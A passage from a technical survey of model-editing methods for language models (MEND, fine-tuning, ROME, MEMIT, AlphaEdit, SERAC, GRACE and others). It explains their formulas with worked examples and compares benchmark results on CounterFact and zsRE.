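| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 87 | 4 | 89 |

KnowledgeEditor failed on all the larger models. Fine-tuning did not, and on the largest one it was only 2 points behind MEND.

In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a T5 model with 770 million weights answered "Donald Trump" to "Who is the president of the USA?" but "David Rice Atchison", a nineteenth-century senator, to "Who is the US president?" After MEND changed the first answer to Joe Biden, the model gave Biden for both questions and still named Emmanuel Macron as president of France.

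Other edits spread too far. When MEND corrected a smaller T5 model's answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president. After an edit to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, the larger model also named Opel as the maker of the Volkswagen Golf and the Ford F-150, although it still got the Mustang and the Jeep Wrangler right. Mitchell and colleagues blame the random queries used in training, which are rarely close enough to the edited fact to teach MEND which facts an edit should leave unchanged.

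MEND makes several edits at once by adding up the separate changes. On the BART question answerer, success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125. Once its network is trained, MEND is very fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for ROME.

MEND also learns from gradients of the unedited model, but each edit changes the model that the next one is applied to. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) addresses this by training the editing network on whole runs of edits, rewarding edits that succeed and leave the model stable. Over 20 rounds of 100 edits, this improved MEND's scores by 23% on average, and by 52% for MALMEN, a successor that *HiEdit* (2026) describes as adapting the same approach to mass editing. In *ALOE* (2026), MEND without such training had almost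 no successful edits after a long run of CounterFact edits on two Llama models, though it did better on Qwen3-8B.

### Fine-tuning as a current baseline

For several years, studies of editing treated fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that those studies used it badly. The studies trained the model on each edit until it was learned, then moved on without returning to it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times in small batches.

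Yang and colleagues compared training on one edit at a time with going through the whole set of edits repeatedly. They used 1,000 factual questions from the zsRE dataset and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. After training on one edit at a time, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last 200 edits but only 51% of the first 200, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly raised overall success from 75% to 99.7%.

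The change also raised the success rate of AdaLoRA from 4% to 91%. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, built from two thin matrices. Another variant, RoseLoRA, stayed at about 1%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its tight limits on which weights can change.

FT-L, a common baseline derived from Zhu and colleagues' method, failed with either order. Yang and colleagues attribute this to FT-L training only on the last token of the answer. Every answer in Zhu and colleagues' T-REx experiments was a single token, so this flaw could not have affected them. Poor results for FT-L on newer models are therefore weak evidence against bounded fine-tuning of BERT.

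Yang and colleagues then tried 160 places to edit in the Llama model. Almost all gave near-perfect reliability, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit need not be made where tracing locates the fact. The choice of place had more effect on generality and on the model's general abilities. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains one feed-forward matrix, which is in layer 22 for this model. The table compares the results of 3,000 edits using LocFT-BF, RLEdit (from *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*), and AlphaEdit and MEMIT, which calculate changes to feed-forward layers directly.

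| Method | zsRE: reliability (%) | zsRE: generality (%) | CounterFact: reliability (%) | CounterFact: generality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability on all three models and all three datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. It also made 100,000 edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights, with 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generality. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning can work well for facts stated in free text. Its best fine-tuning recipe beat specialised editors in all but one comparison, and the paper suggests that poor settings may explain fine-tuning's earlier failures.

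These results matter less for someone who wants to correct only the fact about the president, because with a single edit, order doesn't matter and no later edit can overwrite it. When edits arrive over time, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of them and training on the whole list again, which takes under a second per edit.

Their comparison also leaves out locality. *KLOD* measures it for the same method, after 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same Llama model. Reliability was again 99.8%, but only 1.9% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 51% on zsRE. The model's average score on general tests also fell from 62 to 42 after the CounterFact edits, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost no change. So fine-tuning is now among the most reliable ways to insert a new answer, but it can still change the model's answers about other facts.

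*KLOD* blames the usual loss, which keeps falling as the new answer's probability approaches 100%, so training keeps pushing after the edit has already succeeded. The loss also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other words. *KLOD* replaces it with a sum of three terms:

max(0, log(0.85 / 0.15) − log(p / (1 − p))) + 0.6 · D_other + 1.2 · D_earlier

The first term becomes zero once p, the probability of the new answer, reaches 85%. D_other is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over all the other words, each rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives Trump 60%, Obama 30% and Clinton 10%, and the edit raises Biden from almost nothing to 85%. D_other is then lowest if the other three share the remaining 15% in the same proportions as before, at 9%, 4.5% and 1.5%. D_earlier measures the same divergence for the model's predictions at earlier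 positions in the sentence, where nothing should change.

With this loss, 86.5% of unrelated answers stayed the same after the zsRE edits, but only 44.8% did after the CounterFact edits. Reliability was still above 99%, while generality on CounterFact fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. The method needs no sample of other facts because it compares distributions only on the edited sentences.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, return to the condition that Zhu and colleagues had found too expensive, a limit on how much the loss may rise on things the model should still do well. For a small change Δ to the weights, the rise is approximately

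½ Δᵀ H Δ

where the matrix H measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A uniform bound treats all weights alike, but some combinations of weights can move a long way with almost no effect on this loss. *CrispEdit* removes from each training step the parts that point in sharply curved directions. Zhu and colleagues had derived much the same expression in 2020 and tried a rough version of it on BERT, where it did no better than the simple bound. With a better approximation of H, Ikram and colleagues report high edit success on much larger models, with an average loss of general ability below 1%.

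That average comes from broad tests of skills such as reasoning and following instructions, so it may not reflect changes to individual facts. De Cao and colleagues had made a similar objection to Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures, because a model can keep the same overall accuracy while changing many of its answers.

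## Editing a fact by calculating a change to one layer

Fine-tuning changes an answer through many small steps. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published with their tracing results, instead calculates the whole change to the weights at once. It treats one matrix in the network as a memory of pairs and solves for the change that adds a new pair while disturbing the others as little as possible. The later methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend this calculation to thousands of facts.

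### The three steps of ROME

ROME edits W, the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. W multiplies the vector of neuron activations at one position, called a key k, to produce the layer's output, called a value v, so v = Wk. (Here one key contains the activations of all the neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value.) The columns of K are the keys that W has to handle, and the columns of V are the values it should return for them. Training has made WK close to V. An edit adds a pair (k*, v*), in which k* represents the subject and v* leads the model to the new answer.

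The program first finds k*. For "The president of the United States is ___", it runs the model on the subject, "the United States", and records the activations at the last token, "States". These activations also depend on the preceding words, so the program puts 20 short random texts in front of the subject and averages the activations. Leaving out the random texts lowered ROME's combined test score from 89.2 to 86.1.

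The second step finds v*. The program replaces the layer's output at "States" with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to reduce a weighted sum of two terms:

(average of −log p(new answer | random text + query)) + (KL divergence on "The United States is a ___")

The first term makes the new answer more likely. The second keeps the model's general description of the subject close to the original, so that the model still describes the United States as a country. This step doesn't change any weights.

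The third step chooses the new matrix W′ that will

minimise ‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k* = v*

Suppose W was already the best solution without the new pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The new condition adds a term with an unknown vector L, so that W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

(W′ − W)C = Lk*ᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

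The stored values V have dropped out, which is fortunate because nobody has a list of them. The condition W′k* = v* then determines L:

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the output the edit requires and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number. C summarises which directions the stored keys point in. Meng and colleagues estimated C once from 100,000 activation vectors taken from Wikipedia text and reused it for every edit.

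The change is a column times a row, the same form as MEND's edit for a single token. ROME calculates the row from k* and C instead of training a network to produce it, so it needs no practice edits. One edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### A two-dimensional example

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The current output for k* is (1, 0), so

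L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

and the denominator is 1. Multiplying L by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding this to the identity gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The table shows the layer's output for three keys.

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
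| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The unrelated key is at right angles to k*, so its output stays the same. The similar key overlaps with k* by 0.8, and its output moves by 0.8 times L. In general,

W′k = Wk + L · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk

The edit shifts every key's output along the same line, by an amount that depends on how similar the key is to k*. If two countries have similar keys, editing the president of one also shifts the output for the other towards the new president's name.

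C can reduce this effect for common keys. Suppose the memory holds (1, 0) once, (0, 1) once and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. C then has rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24), and the same edit moves the output for (0.8, 0.6) by only 19% of the full change instead of 80%. But the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, now moves from (0, 1) to about (1.02, −0.02). Real keys have thousands of entries, which makes such conflicts much easier to avoid, but the edit still minimises the total disturbance and does not guarantee that any particular fact survives.

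The key also represents only the subject, not the question. "States" has much the same key in "The capital of the United States is ___", so the edit changes the layer's output there too. The model can still answer correctly if its later layers pick out the information about the capital. However, the only protection ROME adds for other facts about the subject is the "is a" term. *ALOE* lists damage to such facts among the known failures of current editors.

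### How well ROME works on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test these risks. It has 21,919 records drawn from ParaRel's facts and wordings, each replacing a true object with a false one. The model usually gives the false object a low probability before the edit, so the edit has to make a real change. Earlier tests often used new answers that the model was already likely to give. Each record also has two rewordings and ten queries about similar subjects for which the old object is correct. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

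These neighbours make CounterFact a much harder test of locality than zsRE, which pairs each edit with a random unrelated question. On zsRE, no method that Meng and colleagues tried changed GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those questions by more than about one point.

An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer ranks first. For similar subjects, the old answer must remain more probable than the new one. The table gives success rates, in percent, for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 records, with one edit at a time.

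| Method | Edited query | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Bounded fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on both rewordings and similar subjects. Even when MEND was trained on CounterFact rather than general text, it scored 97.0% on rewordings but only 5.5% on similar subjects. On 2,000 records with GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% on the edited statements, 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on similar subjects, where the unedited model scored 83.0%.

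The lenient scoring matters more for rewordings than for the edited query. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one for the edited query, but only 63 points more probable for rewordings. In some of the 96.4% of rewordings counted as successes, the new answer may therefore have been more probable than the old one without being the model's most probable answer.

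An edit can change what a model writes beyond the edited fact. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit, but after MEND made the same change, it described Millikan as a medical scientist. Another ROME edit named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, and the model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift", which the "is a" term is meant to prevent.

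Fifteen volunteers also compared text from ROME with text from bounded fine-tuning, after edits to 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less likely to find it more fluent.

ROME edits a fact in one direction only. An edit to the key for "the United States" changes the answer to "The president of the United States is ___". A query that starts with the president's name and asks for the country uses a different key, so changing its answer requires a second edit.

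ROME edits layer 18 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues chose this layer based on their tracing results, and edits there generalised best in their tests, though the fact isn't necessarily stored there.

### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

ROME requires W′k* to equal v* exactly, and its formula adds only one pair. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, asks for the smallest total error over old and new pairs together:

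minimise Σ ‖W′kᵢ − vᵢ‖² over the old pairs + Σ ‖W′kⱼ − vⱼ‖² over the new pairs

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives, because replacing the exact condition with a squared error gives a direct formula for a whole batch. If the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap that the edits have to close, the solution is

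W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves the old pairs better but fits the new ones less closely. In the two-dimensional example, if C₀ were the identity matrix, the edited key would return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its old value and its new one.

MEMIT spreads the weight change over several layers, because Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that smaller weight changes do less harm. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds a target vector for the output of layer 8 at the subject's last token, much as ROME finds v*. It then edits layer 3 to produce a sixth of the required change in that output. It runs the model again, measures how much of the change is still missing, and edits layer 4 to produce a fifth of that. It continues in this way up to layer 8, which it edits to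 produce the rest.

The largest tests made 10,000 edits to one model. The table shows the CounterFact scores, in percent, on the same measures as before.

| Model and method | Edited query | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME one at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
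| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), no edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME's score of 50% is what random guessing would produce, since the measure compares only two answers. ROME had worked well for up to 10 edits and began to fail at 32. Fine-tuning scored fairly well on the first two measures, but the resulting model could no longer write normal text.

MEMIT also made 10,000 edits from zsRE, this time adding true facts. An answer counted as correct only if it was the model's first choice. The edited model got 96.7% of the edited queries and 89.7% of the rewordings right. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as the unedited model's 27.0%. ROME scored 21.0%, 19.6% and 0.9% on the same three measures.

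MEMIT has little advantage over ROME for changing a single fact, such as who is president. With few edits, ROME did better on rewordings and only slightly worse on similar subjects, probably because it requires the edited layer to produce the new value exactly. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make 10,000 edits, or less than three seconds each. It took this long mostly because the program searched for the target vectors one after another.

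All of those edits went in as a single batch, but real corrections arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Scores on similar subjects fell steadily, although the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

### AlphaEdit: keeping away from stored keys

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so strengthening one side weakens the other. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on the stored keys. If K₀ holds those keys, they look for a projection matrix P with PK₀ = 0. For any change Δ, the edited matrix then satisfies

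(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer returns the same values for the stored keys as before.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (0, 1) leaves the direction (1, 0) free, so the edit can go ahead. Protecting (0.8, 0.6) as well would make P zero and any edit impossible, because the two keys together span the plane.

Fang and colleagues built K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of entries in a key, so hardly any direction is completely unused. They therefore used the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ to measure how strongly the stored keys use each direction, and treated a direction as free if its eigenvalue was at most 0.01. The guarantee is exact for completely unused directions and approximate for the others treated as free.

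With the projection in place, the formula no longer needs C₀. For new keys K₁ and the keys Kₚ of earlier edits, the change to the weights is

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The term with Kₚ protects earlier edits, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes. P depends only on the model, so the program calculates it once and can reuse it for every later edit.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in 20 batches of 100. The scores are again percentages.

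| Model and method | Edited query | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3, ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
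| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit was best on every measure, by a wide margin on Llama 3. But its score on similar subjects fell by 22 points on Llama 3, a large drop for a method meant to leave stored knowledge alone. The projection protects directions common among the sampled keys, and a similar subject's key may differ from the sampled keys in the directions that the edit uses.

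The two sets of GPT-J results also suggest that splitting edits into several batches lowers MEMIT's score on similar subjects. It scored 73.7% after 10,000 edits in one batch, but only 63.6% after 2,000 edits in 20 batches.

*ALOE* retested these methods in 2026 on newer models, with 839 to 1,301 edits, and required the model's full answer to match. The results varied so much between models that a score from one is a poor guide to the next. On CounterFact, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their edits on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. On Qwen3-8B, ROME made 98% of the edits but left at most a fifth of unrelated answers unchanged. AlphaEdit made 98% of the edits on Llama 3.1, with 81% success on rewordings, but left only 33% of unrelated answers unchanged. On Llama 2 it left 84% unchanged but had only 13% success on rewordings. *ALOE* used the older methods' published settings where its software supported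 them, and those settings may not suit every model.

### Why the name of the subject matters

ROME calculates k* from one name for the subject. How strongly the edit affects another name for the same subject depends on (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, where k is the key at that other name. The same quantity determines the damage to similar subjects. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it "whitened similarity". The paper's example edit changes the president of the USA from Biden to Trump. If k* is calculated from "USA", a question about "America" will get the new answer only if the key at "America" is similar enough to k*.

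A larger v* could compensate for a weak match, but it would also change the layer's output more for every other key. For a reliable edit, all names for the subject need keys close to k*, and all other subjects need keys far from it. Yan and colleagues found problems with both requirements in Llama 2. On a scale where the original name scores 1, other names for the same subject generally scored below 0.4. A search through about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text also turned up many unrelated passages with very similar keys. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball player. They report the two kinds of match on different scales, so the figures don't show how often an unrelated passage's key is closer to k* than the key for another of the subject's names.

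They then tested 400 CounterFact facts, editing one at a time and counting only first-choice answers:

| Change to the query | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Query reworded | 63.8 | 71.9 |
| Different name for the subject | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| Long unrelated text added | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Tokens of the name shuffled | 13.0 | 30.0 |

Failures on shuffled names are the least worrying, since a scrambled name no longer clearly refers to the subject. Failures on different names are a realistic problem: an edit that moved Slovenia to Antarctica, for example, often failed when the query used "Republic of Slovenia". ROME also scored only 63.8% on reworded queries, far below its 96.4% on GPT-2 XL. The model is different, but the stricter scoring probably explains part of the gap.

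Yan and colleagues address this by adding a small trained network just before the edited matrix. The network moves the keys of alternative names towards k*, and a gate switches it off for other tokens. For names not seen in training, this raised ROME's success from 62.6% to 75.5%, while locality fell by 1.5 points. Since MEMIT accepts batches, one could also make a separate edit for each common name of a country.

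*ALOE* goes further and learns for each edit which inputs should trigger it. The edited layer computes

output = Wk + Ug(k)

Each column of U carries one edit, and g(k) contains a gate for each edit that is exactly zero when the input doesn't match. The method trains the gates on rewordings of the edited query and on other questions about the same subject. An edit to someone's birthplace should then not change the model's answer about their employer, which is difficult to ensure in ROME because its key depends only on the subject. Across three models and three datasets, *ALOE* made at least 95.5% of its edits and left at least 98.1% of unrelated answers unchanged. But it gave the new answer to only 22 to 47% of rewordings, because most of them didn't open the gate. In one test, the gates averaged 0.86 for the original queries and 0.06 for rewordings. So far, confining edits more precisely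 has made them generalize less well.

### Whether the calculation works on BERT

The tests of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit described here all used next-word models of the GPT type, but the algebra doesn't depend on that. ROME's formula applies to any matrix that turns keys into values, including those in BERT's feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in Mamba, a next-word model that doesn't use self-attention.

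Finding the right key and value is harder in BERT because, unlike in a next-word model, the words after the subject also affect the vector at the subject's last token. Someone adapting ROME would therefore have to average over random text after the subject as well as before it. A key that reflects the question as well as the subject might improve locality, since the keys for "president" and "capital" queries would differ more, but it could make the edit depend more on the wording.

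It's also unclear whether to edit at the subject, as ROME does, or at the blank, as Dai and colleagues did. Their method had some success on BERT but did little when Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL. A method designed for one kind of model may need new settings for the other, or may not work at all.

A suitable test of ROME on BERT would be easy to assemble. CounterFact's facts come from ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues made for BERT, although *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes CounterFact as tailored to GPT-like models. With single-token answers, the search for v* could use the probability at the mask directly. Until someone reports such a test, ROME's scores on GPT models are not a reason to expect the same success on BERT.

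### Editing from a passage of text

News of a new president usually comes not as a fact triple but in an article that also gives the date, the vice president and the previous officeholder. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *FABLE* that models edited with earlier methods for such text could often repeat a passage but not answer questions about it. After one such edit, a model could restate a whole text about the journalist John Mayne but got specific details wrong.

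FABLE first turns the passage into short questions and answers. For each question, it finds the change to the last token's vector that produces the right answer, much as MEMIT finds its target vectors. It then trains layers 4, 5 and 6 to each supply part of that change, while penalising changes to earlier tokens and to 20 unrelated texts. A second stage trains layer 7 to reproduce the whole passage without disturbing the answers. Unlike MEMIT, FABLE trains entire layers instead of solving for one matrix.

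The table shows results on one of the paper's three datasets. The first score is the percentage of each model's answers to detailed questions that contained every key phrase. The second score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model reproduced the passage.

| Method | Llama 3: details | Llama 3: passage | Qwen2.5: details | Qwen2.5: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 23.7 |
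| ROME | 9.5 | 40.0 | 8.5 | 39.2 |
| MEMIT | 12.5 | 49.6 | 11.1 | 49.9 |
| UnKE | 20.6 | 93.4 | 12.9 | 90.2 |
| AnyEdit | 23.7 | 90.3 | 17.6 | 92.0 |
| FABLE | 53.3 | 97.8 | 31.4 | 97.4 |

UnKE and AnyEdit are earlier editors for free text. FABLE more than doubled AnyEdit's score for details on Llama 3, but much of this gain seems to come from the added questions. When Wang and colleagues gave UnKE the same questions and answers, its score for details rose from 20.6% to 54.1%, slightly above FABLE's, and its passage score dropped only to 92.1. FABLE's two stages mainly help the model keep the whole passage while learning the details.

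Someone who wants only the new president's name doesn't much need the model to reproduce the passage, and after the first stage alone, the model answered 55.0% of the detailed questions. This was the best result, but almost half of the questions still lacked a complete answer, and Wang and colleagues tested only one passage at a time.

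## Correcting the answer while leaving the stored fact in place

Editing a model's weights can disturb other answers because the same weights help produce many facts. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and supply the correct fact from outside, through an editable memory, a retrieved passage or a sentence in the prompt. The old fact stays in the network, so the answer changes only if the correction reaches the model and outweighs it.

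### BERT with a table of facts

In *Facts as Experts*, Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020) connected a BERT-style network to a table of 1.54 million Wikidata triples. Each row pairs a subject and a relation with the matching objects, so one row could link (United States, president) to Joe Biden. Anyone can change a row without training the model. The model also selects its answers from a list of people, places and things, so "Joe Biden" is a single answer rather than a sequence of tokens.

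To fill a blank, the network first processes the sentence as usual and turns the vectors at the blank into a query. It compares the query with a vector for each row's subject and relation, and retrieves the best match. The objects in that row give a vector f. The network also makes its own prediction from the sentence, a vector c, and the model mixes the two:

q = λc + (1 − λ)f

The answer is the name whose vector has the largest dot product with q. The weight λ is the model's estimated probability that no row in the table is relevant.

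Suppose the table now has Biden but the network learned Trump. Say c scores Trump 10 and Biden 2, while f scores Trump 2 and Biden 8. If λ is 0.2, Biden wins by 6.8 to 3.6. If λ is 0.5, Trump wins by 6 to 5, even though the model found the right row.

Adding facts worked fairly well. Verga and colleagues removed the facts behind a set of trivia questions from both the training text and the table, and the model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly. Adding the facts to the table afterwards raised this to 48.0%, compared with 56.5% for a model with no facts removed. Overwriting facts was harder. When they replaced every answer with a plausible alternative and updated the table to match, the model gave the new answer only 30% of the time. They attribute the difference to the training text, which was consistent with the added facts but contradicted the replacements.

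Zhu and colleagues tested the same model on 32 changed T-REx facts. Changing only the table produced the new answer for 15 of them (46.9%), and accuracy on the unchanged facts stayed at 60.4%. Since the model missed about 40% of the unchanged facts, the old facts in the weights probably account for only some of the 17 failures. With so few changed facts, chance could also explain part of the gap between the two percentages.

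Training the weights outside the transformer as well, including those that link the table to the predictions, raised success to 75% but lowered accuracy on the other facts by 3 points. With a looser bound on the weights, success was 85% and the loss was 6.5 points. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the table gave no clear advantage over editing BERT-large, but their figures for BERT-large are inconsistent. They give 77.5% success and a loss of less than 4 points in the text, but 72.8% and 6.7 points in the summary table. By the second pair of figures, the model with the table did better than BERT-large.

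In *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the model gave the new answer to 54.5% of questions when the researchers replaced only the outdated triples. It gave the new answer to 70.3% when they also deleted every triple that mentioned the question's subject or the old answer. For a question about the presidency, that would mean deleting everything else the table holds about the United States and the former president.

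### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

SERAC, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, avoids mixing two predictions. It keeps each edit as a piece of text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For every new query, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If β is the highest of these probabilities, then

answer = original model(query) if β < 0.5

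answer = second model(edit, query) if β ≥ 0.5

The second model is a separate, usually smaller network that is trained to answer a question using an edit placed before it in the input. The original model is not used for these answers, so its outdated fact cannot affect them.

Mitchell and colleagues made ten edits at a time. In the table, "success" is the percentage of queries within an edit's scope that got the right new answer, and "changed" is the percentage of other answers that changed. The harder questions include true-or-false questions about the edited fact and unrelated questions that closely resemble ones about that fact. The first two tests used a T5 model with 770 million weights, and the third used a BERT-base fact-checker.

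| Method | Questions: success | Questions: changed | Harder: success | Harder: changed | BERT: success | BERT: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.4 | 32.1 | 10.9 | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 82.3 | 18.7 | 47.8 | 25.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Edit in the prompt | 48.7 | 3.0 | 27.8 | 2.7 | 62.7 | 1.0 |
| SERAC | 98.6 | 0.9 | 91.3 | 2.8 | 87.7 | 5.1 |

On the fact-checker, every method except SERAC did little better than chance. But SERAC also changed the most verdicts that the edits should not have affected, mainly because of its classifier. The classifier correctly dismissed 99.3% of unrelated claims, but only 70.6% of claims that resembled an edit without falling under it. Numbers probably cause some of these errors, because a sentence reporting 105,000 coronavirus deaths looks much like one reporting 111,000, even though the two can require different verdicts.

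Sending a query to the wrong model often produces a wrong answer. On the harder questions, the second model correctly answered only 4 to 12% of those that no edit covered, because it stores little information beyond the edit it receives. This lack of information also limits how well it can combine an edit with other facts. For a question about the new president's home state, for example, the edit supplies the president's name, but the second model may be unable to supply the state.

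Each stored edit takes up about 3 kilobytes, and the order in which edits arrive makes no difference. The extra networks, however, raised the fact-checker's time per query from 7 to 19 milliseconds and its memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes. SERAC also needs example edits for training, although one trained editor worked on T5 models of several sizes.

### GRACE: a stored replacement for a layer's output

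Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, wanted to correct errors as they came in, without any example edits. GRACE attaches a list to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key k, which is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the error, a replacement output v, and a radius ε. For a new input h, the program finds the nearest key and computes

output = v if ‖h − k‖ < ε, and the layer's usual output otherwise

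The program finds v by running 100 steps of gradient descent on v alone, so that the later layers turn it into the right answer. If a new error falls close to an existing key and needs the same answer, the program enlarges that key's radius. If it needs a different answer, the program adds a second key and sets both radii to half the distance between them. In BERT-base, an entry takes 1,537 numbers: 768 for the key, 768 for the replacement and one for the radius.

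One test used a BERT model that sorted US Supreme Court cases into 11 topics. It was 99% accurate on cases from 1982 to 1991 but only 55% accurate on later ones, partly because the rules for assigning topics had changed. After 381 corrections, GRACE got 82% of the corrected cases and 81% of the older ones right, while ordinary fine-tuning got 52% of each. Accuracy on the older cases still fell by 18 points with GRACE, even though it left the model's weights unchanged. Some of those cases must have been within the radius of a stored key, so leaving the weights alone doesn't guarantee locality.

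On larger models, the radii seem too small instead. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied edits from zsRE one after another to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The table gives reliability, generality and locality in percent.

| Method | 1 edit: rel. | 1 edit: gen. | 1 edit: loc. | 1,000 edits: rel. | 1,000 edits: gen. | 1,000 edits: loc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85 | 80 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
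| GRACE | 99 | 36 | 100 | 93 | 8 | 100 |
| WISE | 98 | 92 | 100 | 77 | 72 | 100 |

GRACE retained nearly all its edits but rarely applied them to reworded questions. As the list of edits grows, more keys lie close together, and GRACE has to shrink their radii.

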